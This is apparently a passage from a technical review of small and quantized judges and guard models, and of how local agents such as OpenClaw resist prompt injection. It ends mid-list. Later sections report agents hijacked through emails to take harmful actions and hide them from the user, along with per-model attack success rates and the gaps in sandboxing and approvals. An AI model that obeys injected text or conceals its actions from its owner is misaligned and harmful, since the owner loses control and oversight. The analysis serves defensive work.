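*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and even a unanimous verdict counted for no more than that.

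Mixing model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel beat every individual judge. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Laddha and colleagues' three-judge panels gained only 0.06 percentage points. An operator with memory for three small judges should first check, on known failures, whether the second and third catch anything the first misses. If they don't, one larger judge is probably a better use of the memory.

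### Swapping the answers

Order effects are easier to detect than shared errors because a judge should prefer the same reply after the two replies swap places. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32.0% of the pairs after a swap, while the hosted MiniMax models changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested, more accurate judges tended to change their verdicts less often (correlation −0.96).

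Very small judges can favor one position so strongly that the content of the replies has little effect on their choice. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters chose the second reply about 80% of the time, regardless of which reply came second.

Repeating the same question does not reveal whether a judge favors an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was the most repeatable judge they tested, with a reliability of 0.992 across identical runs, but it also had the strongest order bias, with one position winning 69% of the time when it should have won half. The hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weaker order bias, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

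The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, with the replies in both orders, and treat conflicting verdicts as undecided. This doubles the number of judge calls. It also works only for comparisons, such as deciding which of two builds gives safer replies, because a judge that passes or fails a single reply has no order to reverse.

### A 4-bit judge in four languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) ran this swap test with a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, which fits on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. KC took ten good answers in each of four languages and made worse copies by cutting or shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names or adding repetition. The original should always win, so the test needs no human labels. The judge saw 100 pairs per language, each in both orders.

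| Language | Correct verdicts (%) | Same choice in both orders (%) | Correct in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5 | 63 | 63 |
| Hindi | 83.5 | 67 | 67 |
| Arabic | 77.0 | 64 | 59 |
| Swahili | 66.0 | 48 | 40 |

The last column follows from the other two if the judge declared no ties. On that assumption, every English and Hindi choice that stayed the same when the order was swapped was correct, which is a good reason to run both orders. In Swahili, the judge was right in both orders on only 40 of the 100 pairs. KC compares the judge's Swahili verdicts to coin flips, but random guessing would be right in both orders on only about 25 pairs.

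KC's measure of average order bias, the difference in win rate between the two positions, understates much of this inconsistency. In English it was only 7 points, although the judge's choice changed on 37 of the 100 pairs when the answers swapped positions. The judge favoured the first position both times on about 22 of those pairs and the second on about 15, so most of the bias cancelled out in the average.

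The results cannot show whether quantization weakened the judge, because KC did not run the 16-bit original. Qwen2.5-7B may judge Swahili just as badly at full precision. The comparison between languages is also rough, since each language has only ten source answers. One kind of damage is applied to capitalised words, which Hindi and Arabic do not have, so the pairs may not be equally hard across languages.

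### Quantizing only the judge

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) ran three judges at 16 bits and in two 4-bit formats on the same 2,985 pairs of replies from RewardBench. They counted how often each judge's preferred reply changed.

| Judge | Accuracy at 16 bits (%) | Verdicts changed by NF4 (%) | Verdicts changed by plain rounding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
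| Mistral-7B | 72.6 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4 | 17.0 | 37.6 |

The change in accuracy barely reflected how many verdicts changed. Plain rounding changed 190 of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts, but 94 became wrong and 96 became right, so its accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points. Under NF4, about one in six of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts changed, while its accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

Shewale and colleagues also tested reward models, which give each reply a single score. These allow a better comparison across sizes because the developers trained them with one recipe. Plain 4-bit rounding changed 12.3% of the choices made by a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, 6.2% at 1.7 billion, 2.3% at 4 billion and 1.6% at 8 billion. The smaller models had more close calls. Under NF4, 25% of the smallest model's comparisons had a margin smaller than two standard deviations of the rounding noise, compared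 with 7% for the largest. Small judges therefore tend to be less accurate before compression and to change more of their verdicts after it.

The team also gave the two 7-billion-weight judges wrong but persuasive mathematics solutions. Under NF4, Qwen2.5-7B preferred the wrong solution more often than before (5.9% against 4.9%), while Mistral-7B did so less often (9.0% against 10.7%).

The experiment probably understates how unreliable the judges would be in a working scaffold, because Shewale and colleagues removed parse failures by reading each judge's preference from the probabilities of "A" and "B", and removed order bias by averaging over both orders. They also tested choices between replies, not pass-or-fail safety verdicts, so the effect of 4-bit rounding on the share of failures a judge catches remains unmeasured. Kaya's 4-bit judge missed many harmful replies, but without a 16-bit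 version of the same judge for comparison, we can't tell how many of those misses the rounding caused. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also relies on a quantized judge and acknowledges that the effect of quantization on the scores is unknown.

Changing the program that runs a local judge can alter its answers as much as mild quantization does. In a check of 1,200 decisions by the 4-billion-weight model in *Chinese Decision*, moving the 16-bit weights to a different program and going from 16 to 8 bits within one program each changed 0.8% of the answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* warns that a hosted judge can change too, because services that pass requests to several providers may serve the same model name at different precisions and switch between them without notice. An operator who uses a hosted judge as the reference for a local one should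 use a single provider and record which provider answered each request.

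## Guard models built to be small

A guard model has a narrower task than a judge: it only has to label a message as safe or unsafe and name the kind of harm. Meta relied on this narrower task in 2024 when it compressed Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 to fit on a phone. Newer guards have since surpassed it, but it is still a good example of what a guard loses when compressed, because Fedorov and colleagues documented each compression step and published results for nine languages.

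### From 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes

The team started from Llama 3.2 1B. To decide which of its 16 processing blocks to remove, they compared each block's input with its output over a few thousand batches of text:

similarity = (x_in · x_out) / (‖x_in‖ ‖x_out‖)

If a block turns (3, 4) into (3.3, 3.9), the similarity is 0.998, so the block changes very little and the model can probably do without it. A block that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) has a similarity of 0.6 and changes its input much more. The paper's instruction to cut the blocks with low similarity is presumably a slip. The team removed four blocks, then cut each remaining block from 8,192 neurons to 6,400, using each neuron's average squared activation to measure its importance.

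| Step | Size afterwards (gigabytes) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B at 16 bits | 2.8 |
| Remove blocks and neurons | 2.1 |
| Store the main layers in 4 bits, with rounding simulated in training | 0.9 |
| Store the input vocabulary in 4 bits, by plain rounding | 0.5 |
| Cut the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 20 | 0.44 |

The last step is possible only because the guard, unlike a chat model, writes just "safe", "unsafe", category numbers and a little formatting. The output layer computes a score for every token the model might write next, so dropping the unused tokens shrank it from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000. The scores of the remaining 20 tokens did not change. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) made a related change to an image guard by turning each category name into a single token, which cut the time per image by 18% and raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

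Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter guard then recovered some of the lost performance. It raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary training on the same task. The finished guard ran on a Motorola phone and began outputting its verdict within 2.5 seconds.

### Why labelling tolerates compression

A guard's verdict depends mostly on its first token. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write the probability that a message is unsafe as

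p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

where each z is the model's raw score for that word. The guard blocks the message if p reaches a threshold such as 0.5. As with refusals, compression mainly flips the close calls. If it lowers the gap between the two scores by 0.4, a message with a gap of 4 goes from 98% to 97% and stays blocked, while one with a gap of 0.2 goes from 55% to 45% and gets through. But each message poses only one such choice, or a few if the category matters too. A chat model makes hundreds of choices in a row, and an early error can redirect everything that follows.

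Short verdicts are also less likely to break off early. In the earlier example of a judge with a 0.06% chance of stopping too early at each token, 16% of 300-token verdicts broke off. Only 0.3% of five-token verdicts would.

Training with the rounding in place also helps. Fedorov and colleagues trained their guard this way on safety labels, so it could adapt to the losses from rounding on the task it would perform, whereas a chat model would have to recover its skill at everything users ask for. Twagirayezu and Mitra saw a similar contrast in clinical models, which lost more at 4 bits on open-ended answers than on multiple-choice questions.

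The guard's output is narrow, but it still has to interpret whatever people write, in any language, and the compressed guard did worse at this.

### False alarms outside English

The table compares the phone guard with Llama Guard 3-1B, which started from the same model but kept all its blocks and 16-bit weights. The last three columns show how many of 10,000 harmless messages each guard would wrongly block, calculated from the false-positive rates.

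| Language | F1, 1B guard | F1, phone guard | Wrongly blocked, 1B guard | Wrongly blocked, phone guard | Wrongly blocked, 8B guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 900 | 840 | 400 |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 120 | 720 | 360 |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 600 | 1,350 | 320 |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 1,110 | 1,110 | 380 |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 840 | 840 | 230 |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 1,080 | 1,120 | 600 |
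| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 880 | 1,040 | 500 |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 990 | 1,300 | 340 |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 830 | 1,210 | 480 |

In English, the phone guard was slightly better than the larger one. In the other eight languages, its false alarm rate was higher in six and lower in none. The average rate was 10.9%, compared with 8.1% for the larger guard, while average F1 was only about one point lower. Fedorov and colleagues write that the phone guard's F1 was as good or better in five of the eight languages, but their table shows four.

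F1 can hide changes in a guard's behavior. In German, the score barely moved even though false alarms more than doubled, which is possible only if the guard also caught more harmful messages. If half the German test messages were harmful, the share it caught would have risen from about 79% to 83%. The guard seems to have become more likely to flag German messages in general, and a higher threshold might correct that. In French, the guard blocked six times as many harmless messages and, if half the test messages were again harmful, caught fewer of the harmful ones (83%, down from 90%), so no threshold would fully restore the earlier results.

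These figures come from Meta's own unpublished test set, with no sample sizes or confidence intervals. The two guards have identical Italian scores to three decimals, which suggests a small sample or a copying error. The 1B guard's French false-positive rate is only a third of the 8B guard's, so it may be low by chance, which would exaggerate the jump. The test also uses the hazard categories that Meta trained its guards on. GPT-4, which had no such training, wrongly flagged 15.2% of the harmless English messages.

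The table also cannot show which compression step caused the false alarms, because the team changed the model's depth, width, precision and training together. In English, for example, the phone guard beat the 1B guard by half a point of F1, but distillation added 1.3 points, so without it the phone guard would probably have scored slightly worse than the 1B guard.

### Classifiers for ordinary processors

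By 2026, developers had built much smaller guards than Meta's. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3-8B to label about 97,000 prompts and trained several student models on those labels. One is a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights that writes its verdict as text. Another is DistilBERT, an encoder with 66 million weights. An encoder reads the whole message in one pass and outputs scores directly instead of writing text.

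The team tested the classifiers on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless English prompts, with labels that did not come from the teacher.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught (%) | Harmless prompts blocked (%) | Time per prompt on a desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B (teacher) | 73.6 | 4.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.8 | 3.8 | 128 ms (8-bit build) |
| DistilBERT | 77.1 | 10.3 | 24 ms |

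The Qwen student performed nearly as well as a teacher 16 times its size. DistilBERT caught the largest share of harmful prompts but blocked more than twice as many harmless ones as the teacher did. All three models used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so DistilBERT's higher catch rate may only reflect a tendency to flag more prompts. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) also argues for encoders on small devices. Its 395-million-parameter model is about 100 times faster than a guard that writes out its reasoning.

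da Cruz Filho and colleagues add that more than 98% of the prompts these classifiers blocked were harmful, but that is because the test had nearly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. Suppose an office assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. At the measured rates, DistilBERT would catch 77 of the harmful messages and block about 1,020 harmless ones, so only 7% of its blocks would be correct. For the Qwen student, the figure would be 16%. The real numbers should be better, since the team chose many of the harmless prompts for their resemblance to harmful ones.

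About two-thirds of the training prompts were safe, and only about 1,300 concerned self-harm. To keep the students from defaulting to "safe", the team gave rare categories more weight, counting each self-harm example roughly eight times. Without this weighting, one very small student caught 26.0% of harmful prompts instead of 48.7%. Its false alarms also fell from 16.7% to 9.0%, so an operator who judged the guard by complaints about blocked messages would have preferred the unweighted version.

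Some categories were hard for every model. On the full test, the classifiers caught only about 14% of harmful advice, which includes bad medical, legal and financial guidance. The 8-billion-weight teacher did no better than students with 4 million weights, so a clinic that wants to catch dangerous medical advice can't count on a larger guard of the same kind. da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, because such advice often doesn't look harmful in isolation. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found a similar spread between categories on rules based on Instagram's policies, where guards averaged an F1 of 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation.

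The students can also learn the teacher's mistakes. The teacher was quantized to 4 bits when it labelled the prompts, so any labelling errors this caused went into the training data.

### One guard at different precisions

Most operators will download a 16-bit guard and round it to 4 bits, or use someone else's rounded copy, rather than train one to tolerate that precision. There is little published evidence on how this rounding affects a text guard. The clearest comparison is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which gives results for Llama Guard 3-8B on model replies before and after rounding to 8 bits, but no lower.

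| Replies | Unsafe replies caught, 16-bit → 8-bit (%) | Safe replies flagged, 16-bit → 8-bit (%) | F1, 16-bit → 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1 → 92.5 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 0.939 → 0.936 |
| Other languages | 80.5 → 78.5 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 0.862 → 0.851 |
| Tool use | 88.4 → 86.5 | 17.6 → 15.5 | 0.825 → 0.827 |

Meta calls the effect negligible, which is fair for English. But in all three rows, the guard caught fewer unsafe replies and its false alarms stayed level or fell, which suggests it became slightly more lenient. Out of 1,000 unsafe replies involving tools, it would miss 135 instead of 116, although its F1 rose slightly.

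The Qwen student lost more at 8 bits. Its score for naming the right category on the main test set fell from 0.503 to 0.467. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the drop to borderline decisions, but the 8-bit build also ran in different software, which could explain part of it.

There is even less evidence at 4 bits. Wang and Li used GPTQ to compress a 14-billion-weight guard and report that it kept over 98% of its benchmark accuracy. They describe the result as having 3.3 billion parameters, but GPTQ does not remove weights. The 3.3 billion figure probably reflects storage, since 14 billion 4-bit weights take up as much space as 3.5 billion 16-bit ones. The overall percentage also doesn't show whether the accuracy loss was concentrated in one language or in harmful messages.

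General models used for labelling provide an indirect comparison. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks* (2024) tested 4-bit AWQ builds on 16 tasks. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.3 points on average, but more than 4 points on each of three classification tasks. Very small models may lose much more. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026), quantization cut Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy at writing software commands from 62.3% to 16.8% when the model could not reason first. A guard of that size might lose less, because labelling takes fewer tokens than writing commands. Its operator should still measure the loss.

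A direct test would take little work. An operator could run the 16-bit guard and its 4-bit build on the same few hundred labelled messages in each language that users write in, then compare how many harmful messages each one misses and how many harmless ones it blocks.

### Size, settings and language in newer guards

Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes. It labels messages safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator decides whether to treat controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores on seven sets of English prompts. Its headline averages use whichever mode scored higher on each set. An operator has to choose one mode for all traffic, so the table also gives the average for each mode.

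| Weights | Better mode for each set | Strict only | Loose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 88.1 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| 4 billion | 89.3 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| 8 billion | 90.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 |

In English, a guard 13 times the size of the smallest one scores less than two points higher in either mode. The choice of mode can matter far more. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the smallest guard scored 65.1 in strict mode and 77.7 in loose mode. These tests partly measure whether the guard sets its threshold for harmful content where the people who labelled the data set theirs.

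Size seems to matter more in languages other than English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the 0.6-billion-weight guard in strict mode scored 90.2 in English, against 91.6 for the 4-billion-weight one. Averaged over 30 other languages, the scores were 72.2 and 79.8. English and Chinese make up almost half of the training data, while French and German have about 3% each. A larger model may apply what it learned in one language to another better, though the report does not test this.

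*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports Qwen3Guard's scores by language on another test. In loose mode, increasing the model from 0.6 to 4 billion weights raised F1 by 2.7 points in English and 5.2 in the less common languages grouped as "others". Increasing it to 8 billion added almost nothing. In strict mode, size made almost no difference in English, where all three versions scored between 80.5 and 81.3. A small guard may therefore be nearly as good as a large one for English-speaking users, but an operator serving Indonesian or Swahili speakers has more reason to find memory for the 4-billion-weight version.

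### Unfamiliar prompts

Guards may do well on public tests because similar prompts were in their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, with 5 billion weights, had the smallest gap, 6.5 points. A guard with a small gap may still have done poorly, because detection rates on the new prompts ranged from only 3% to 50%.

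The way the new prompts are framed may also be a cause, alongside their unfamiliarity. About half of them present a harmful request as research or business work, which makes it harder to recognise than a plain request, whether or not a guard has seen similar ones. Separating the two causes would require new prompts written in the style of the public ones.

In the same study, results also depended heavily on what a guard was built to flag. The Llama Guard models passed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones, far below Meta's own figures. Of the 935 harmful prompts, 700 were collected jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard has a category for jailbreak attempts, but Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on kinds of harmful content and released a separate 86-million-weight model, Prompt Guard, to detect attacks. An operator who installs only Llama Guard may therefore lack the attack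 detection that Meta expected to run alongside it.

Young also found that Granite Guardian 3.2 and an NVIDIA guard sometimes answered a harmful request instead of labelling it. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 can't fail this way because it can output only 20 different tokens, too few to write an answer.

A guard model's verdict on a familiar message can change when the message appears in an unfamiliar context. Many office assistants add retrieved documents to a user's question before sending it to the model. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding five documents changed input guards' verdicts on about 14% of safe questions. Some of those changes corrected a mistake, but about a third replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. An operator should therefore test the guard on the full text it will receive, including the documents.

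### A filter meant to protect quantized chat models

Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, designed a phone filter to make up for weak refusals in quantized chat models. One of their worries was that an attacker could publish a model that behaves well at full precision but turns harmful once quantized. Their filter is an encoder with only 15 million weights that takes about 135 milliseconds on a phone to decide whether the chat model should answer a prompt.

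The team ran seven small quantized chat models with and without the filter, using 170 harmful prompts both as written and rewritten with two jailbreak methods. On average, the filter cut unsafe responses by at least 87%. Against one of the jailbreaks, no unsafe responses got through.

Those results cover only harmful prompts, and an automatic check counted any refusal as safe, so a filter that blocked every message would have scored 100%. The only evidence about harmless prompts comes from the team's own dataset, where the filter wrongly blocked 2.9% of them. GPT-4o generated that whole dataset, including the training prompts, and people's real questions are likely to be more varied.

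The harmful prompts may not have been entirely new to the filter either. Nakka and colleagues compared the 2,440 prompts in their dataset with the 120 in the larger of their two harmful sets and found 124 highly similar pairs. They consider this minimal because there are 292,800 possible pairs. But the important number is how many of the 120 test prompts have a close match in the dataset, and 124 pairs could involve a handful of them or nearly all.

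The experiment also did not include full-precision versions of the chat models. Three of the seven gave unsafe responses to more than 80% of the plain harmful prompts, but they might have done the same at 16 bits. The filter may therefore be making up for poor safety training rather than damage from quantization. The cause may not matter to an operator, since compressing the chat model doesn't change how the filter classifies a prompt. But the filter reads only the prompt, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent question.

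## A local agent with tools: which protections depend on the model

A filter that reads only the user's prompt can't catch a harmful instruction that arrives later, in an email the assistant opens. This matters most for assistants that can act, such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw runs on hosted models or on local models served by programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp, and its developers publish detailed advice about which models to trust with which permissions.

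### What the agent can reach

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs on the owner's machine. It passes messages from chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. The model can read and change files, run commands, search the web, control a browser and send messages. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the model can also create scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends and run commands on a Mac the owner has paired. NVIDIA suggests using the agent to install software and debug the errors through the terminal.

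Strangers normally can't give the agent orders. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine. Most chat channels reply to unknown senders with a pairing code, and the agent works only in group chats on an approved list.

These controls check who is writing to the agent, but not what the agent reads. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's email, the model receives the text of every message along with the request. So anyone who knows the owner's email address can send text to the model, as can anyone who writes a web page, attachment or log file that the agent opens.

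The owner may never find out about an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a scenario in which a user asks whether any emails are urgent. In a successful attack, the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary and otherwise answers normally.

### The advice on small models

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends the best current model for any agent that can run tools or touch files. Its rule for agents that have tools or read untrusted mail is "Do not use older/weaker/smaller tiers". It advises anyone who has to use a small model to restrict it to read-only tools in a sandbox, with little file access and usually no web access. For a chat-only assistant with trusted input and no tools, "smaller models are usually fine".

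A chat-only assistant with trusted input is the exception because prompt injection requires untrusted text that contains the instruction and a tool to carry it out, and this assistant has neither. It can still give bad advice or answer a request it should refuse.

OpenClaw's *Local models* advises downloading the largest available build and avoiding small or heavily quantized ones. It also warns that local models lack the safety filters that hosted providers run. According to OpenClaw, the software's audit command warns the owner if a model with 300 billion weights or fewer has web or browser tools but no sandbox. Nearly every model that fits on a laptop or an office server is that small.

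### What 272,000 attacks measured

OpenClaw supports its advice with a comparison based on 272,000 attacks from a public competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. In the competition, 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if ordinary code confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a judge model found that the agent's final answer had concealed it. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so their success rates are probably higher than an outsider's would be on a single attempt.

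Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded more often against the cheaper models: 0.5% of the time for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. The true gap may be wider, because only Haiku reasoned before acting, and reasoning seemed to make another model, Kimi K2, harder to hijack.

The differences between developers were much larger. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models in the competition, and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, which had about the same score on a test of hard science questions. Across all the models, the correlation between that score and attack success was weak and not significant (−0.31). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which its name suggests is a smaller model, was also harder to hijack than the older Nova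 1 Premier. That supports OpenClaw's warning about older models better than its warning about smaller ones.

These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because they mostly exclude attacks the user could have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. By the same calculation, Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

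Even a low attack success rate gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are rarely independent, but successes in the competition accumulated at a roughly steady rate.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the differences, because most of the attacks had first succeeded against the easily hijacked models. Still, it suggests that an operator who switches from a well-defended hosted model to an open one may lose a lot of resistance to attack, even if the open model is large.

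### Experience or measurement

All the open models in the competition had at least 70 billion parameters, and nobody compared a quantized build with its original. The results therefore can't show how much less resistant a small or quantized model is.

OpenClaw's warnings also predate the competition data. A version of *Local models* dated 12 January 2026, when the project was still called Clawdbot, warned that small or "aggressively quantized" models raise the risk of prompt injection. The 300-billion-weight line in OpenClaw's audit guide dates from 21 January 2026, about two months before the competition paper. The advice on local models seems to rest on the developers' experience, and the competition later gave some support to the part about hosted models.

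Attacks on OpenClaw itself don't show that hosted models are always safer. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), prompt injection compromised the agent 37% of the time with the hosted GPT-5.2, 35% with Llama-4-Maverick and 31% with DeepSeek-R1. Without injection, the rates were 7% to 10%. Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 are open models, but both have more than 300 billion parameters, so these results can't be applied to models small enough to run on a laptop.

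*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) compared four hosted models and found that the type of attack mattered as much as the model, so a single success rate per model can hide large differences between attacks. One type succeeded 3.3% of the time against Claude Opus and 75.0% against Claude Sonnet. In another, the harmful step succeeded at least 77% of the time against every model once the agent had accepted the planted material.

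A small model might even resist some attacks because it is bad at using tools. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026), which attacked OpenClaw running on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, uses two measures that help distinguish this from real resistance. One counts how often the injected text triggers any tool call, and the other counts only calls to the tool the attacker wanted. A model that scores high on the first and low on the second is easy to manipulate but usually fails to call the right tool. This is poor protection, because a more capable small model would call it.

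OpenClaw's caution is still reasonable, because resistance to prompt injection depends on the model's weights, which quantization alters. But how much resistance a 4-bit, 8-billion-weight model loses is unknown, and the 300-billion-weight cutoff is a rule of thumb. Dziemian and colleagues have published their test environment, so someone could measure the loss by running a small model and its 4-bit version through the same scenarios.

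### Protections that code enforces

Some of OpenClaw's protections work the same way whichever model is running. The table lists the main ones and their most obvious gaps.

| Protection | What the code does | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tool lists | removes forbidden tools, so the model can't call them | an allowed tool may be able to do the same thing |
| Sandbox | runs tools in a container, with no access, read-only access or full access to the agent's workspace | tools that send messages still reach the outside world |
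| Command approvals | runs a command only if the policy, the list of allowed commands and, where required, the user all agree | the user may approve without reading |
| Sender lists | ignores messages from people the owner hasn't approved | approved people forward untrusted text |
| Removal of chat markers | deletes text that imitates the boundaries between speakers | injected instructions in ordinary words pass through |

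Removing chat markers matters more on a local machine. Some local servers treat the written form of a chat-template marker in outside text as a real marker, so text from a web page could look to the model like a system instruction. OpenClaw deletes the markers used by common local model families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, before outside text reaches the model. OpenAI and Anthropic do their own cleaning, so someone who moves from a hosted model to a local one loses that protection and needs OpenClaw's.

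OpenClaw also puts labels around outside text to mark it as untrusted. Code adds the labels reliably, but they help only if the model treats the text between them as information, not orders. This protection is therefore model-dependent, as is a guard model that screens incoming mail.

One of OpenClaw's suggestions combines the two kinds of protection. A separate reader agent without tools summarises untrusted mail, and the main agent sees only the summary. Code prevents the reader from running commands, even if an email misleads it. But an injected instruction could still reach the main agent through the summary, depending on the reader's model.

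The code also has to handle tool requests that small models sometimes write as ordinary text instead of in the required format. OpenClaw accepts one such text format, and only if the name exactly matches a currently available tool. It leaves other text alone and warns operators not to add a program that turns everything resembling a request into an action. Such a program would make a weak model appear more capable, but it could also run a command that the model was only quoting.

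### How enforced protections fail

Protections in code work only when they are switched on, and OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default. It also runs commands directly on the owner's machine without asking, and calls the lack of approval prompts "intentional UX", a convenience for a single trusted owner. With these defaults, an owner using a strong hosted model relies on that model to resist malicious instructions. If the owner uses a small local model instead, very little stops a malicious email from triggering commands on the machine.

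Other settings look protective without being so. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists dozens of problems that the audit command can find, including these:

- The owner has filled in the sandbox settings but left the sandbox itself off.
- The agent can't use the file-editing tools but can still run commands, which can edit files.
- The owner has blocked commands by pattern, but the software compares only exact names.
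- A strict general profile is in place, but one agent's own settings override it.

A setting called lean mode could similarly mislead the owner of a small model. It removes the browser, messaging and several other tools so that the model has fewer to confuse and makes fewer malformed tool calls. It keeps file editing, command execution and any web search the owner has set up, so the owner still needs a sandbox.

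OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes an elevated mode that deliberately runs commands outside the sandbox. The mode's "full" setting also skips approvals, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*.

The model can also change while the permissions stay the same. OpenClaw's sample configuration for mixed use has Claude Sonnet as the main model and a local model as the first fallback, which takes over for a turn when the hosted service returns an error. During an outage, an agent that the owner tested with Sonnet may read the same inbox, with the same tools, using an untested 4-bit model. The sandbox and tool lists would be as strong as before, so the safest approach is to set them for the weakest model in the configuration.

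Code can have bugs too. An advisory in the vulnerability database OSV describes one in OpenClaw's protection of its own settings. The developers kept a list of settings that the model must not change, but the list fell behind as they added new settings. A hijacked model with access to the owner's configuration tool could have weakened the rules on commands or network access, and the change would have survived a restart. Since version 2026.4.23, the model can change only the settings on an approved list, so it can't change a setting the developers forget to add, even a harmless one.

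Approvals can fail because of the person giving them. Suppose an agent asks for permission 40 times each working day, and one request a month is harmful. That is about one in 800, so a person who approves everything without reading is right 99.9% of the time. Even careful reading may not help much, since the harmful actions in the competition always resembled the task at hand. A list of harmless commands that run without approval can reduce the number of prompts, but the list has to be narrow. For instance, allowing the Python interpreter can allow any Python program to run unless the owner turns on a stricter check.

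### Letting code overrule a judge

Where a permission rule can't assess the content of an action, a judge model can try, which raises the question of whose verdict should win when the two disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the September 2026 paper behind the rule that a mechanical rejection always stands, tested that rule in systems that rewrite their own prompts. One model proposes a change p, ordinary code checks it, and a judge grades it. The system applies the change only if

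M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

where M is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check and T is 1 if the judge approves. The code limits the number of edits, looks for new instructions to use tools, and makes sure that the prompt still works with the software. After applying the change, the system reruns the tests and undoes it if the score has fallen.

Over about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them passed both the mechanical checks and the judge but made performance worse, and one of those six cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge couldn't predict a change's effect from its text, so measuring the result was also necessary.

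If a weak local judge approves everything, T is always 1 and the decision depends only on the mechanical checks and the tests. This fallback works only if the software counts an unreadable verdict as a rejection. In an early prototype, a change deleted the judge's entire rubric, and the software replaced the resulting unreadable verdicts with a middle score of 3. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores were, so the system chose the broken prompt as the best.

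Code can't correct every error of judgement. The paper lists three kinds of failure without a mechanical answer, including these two:

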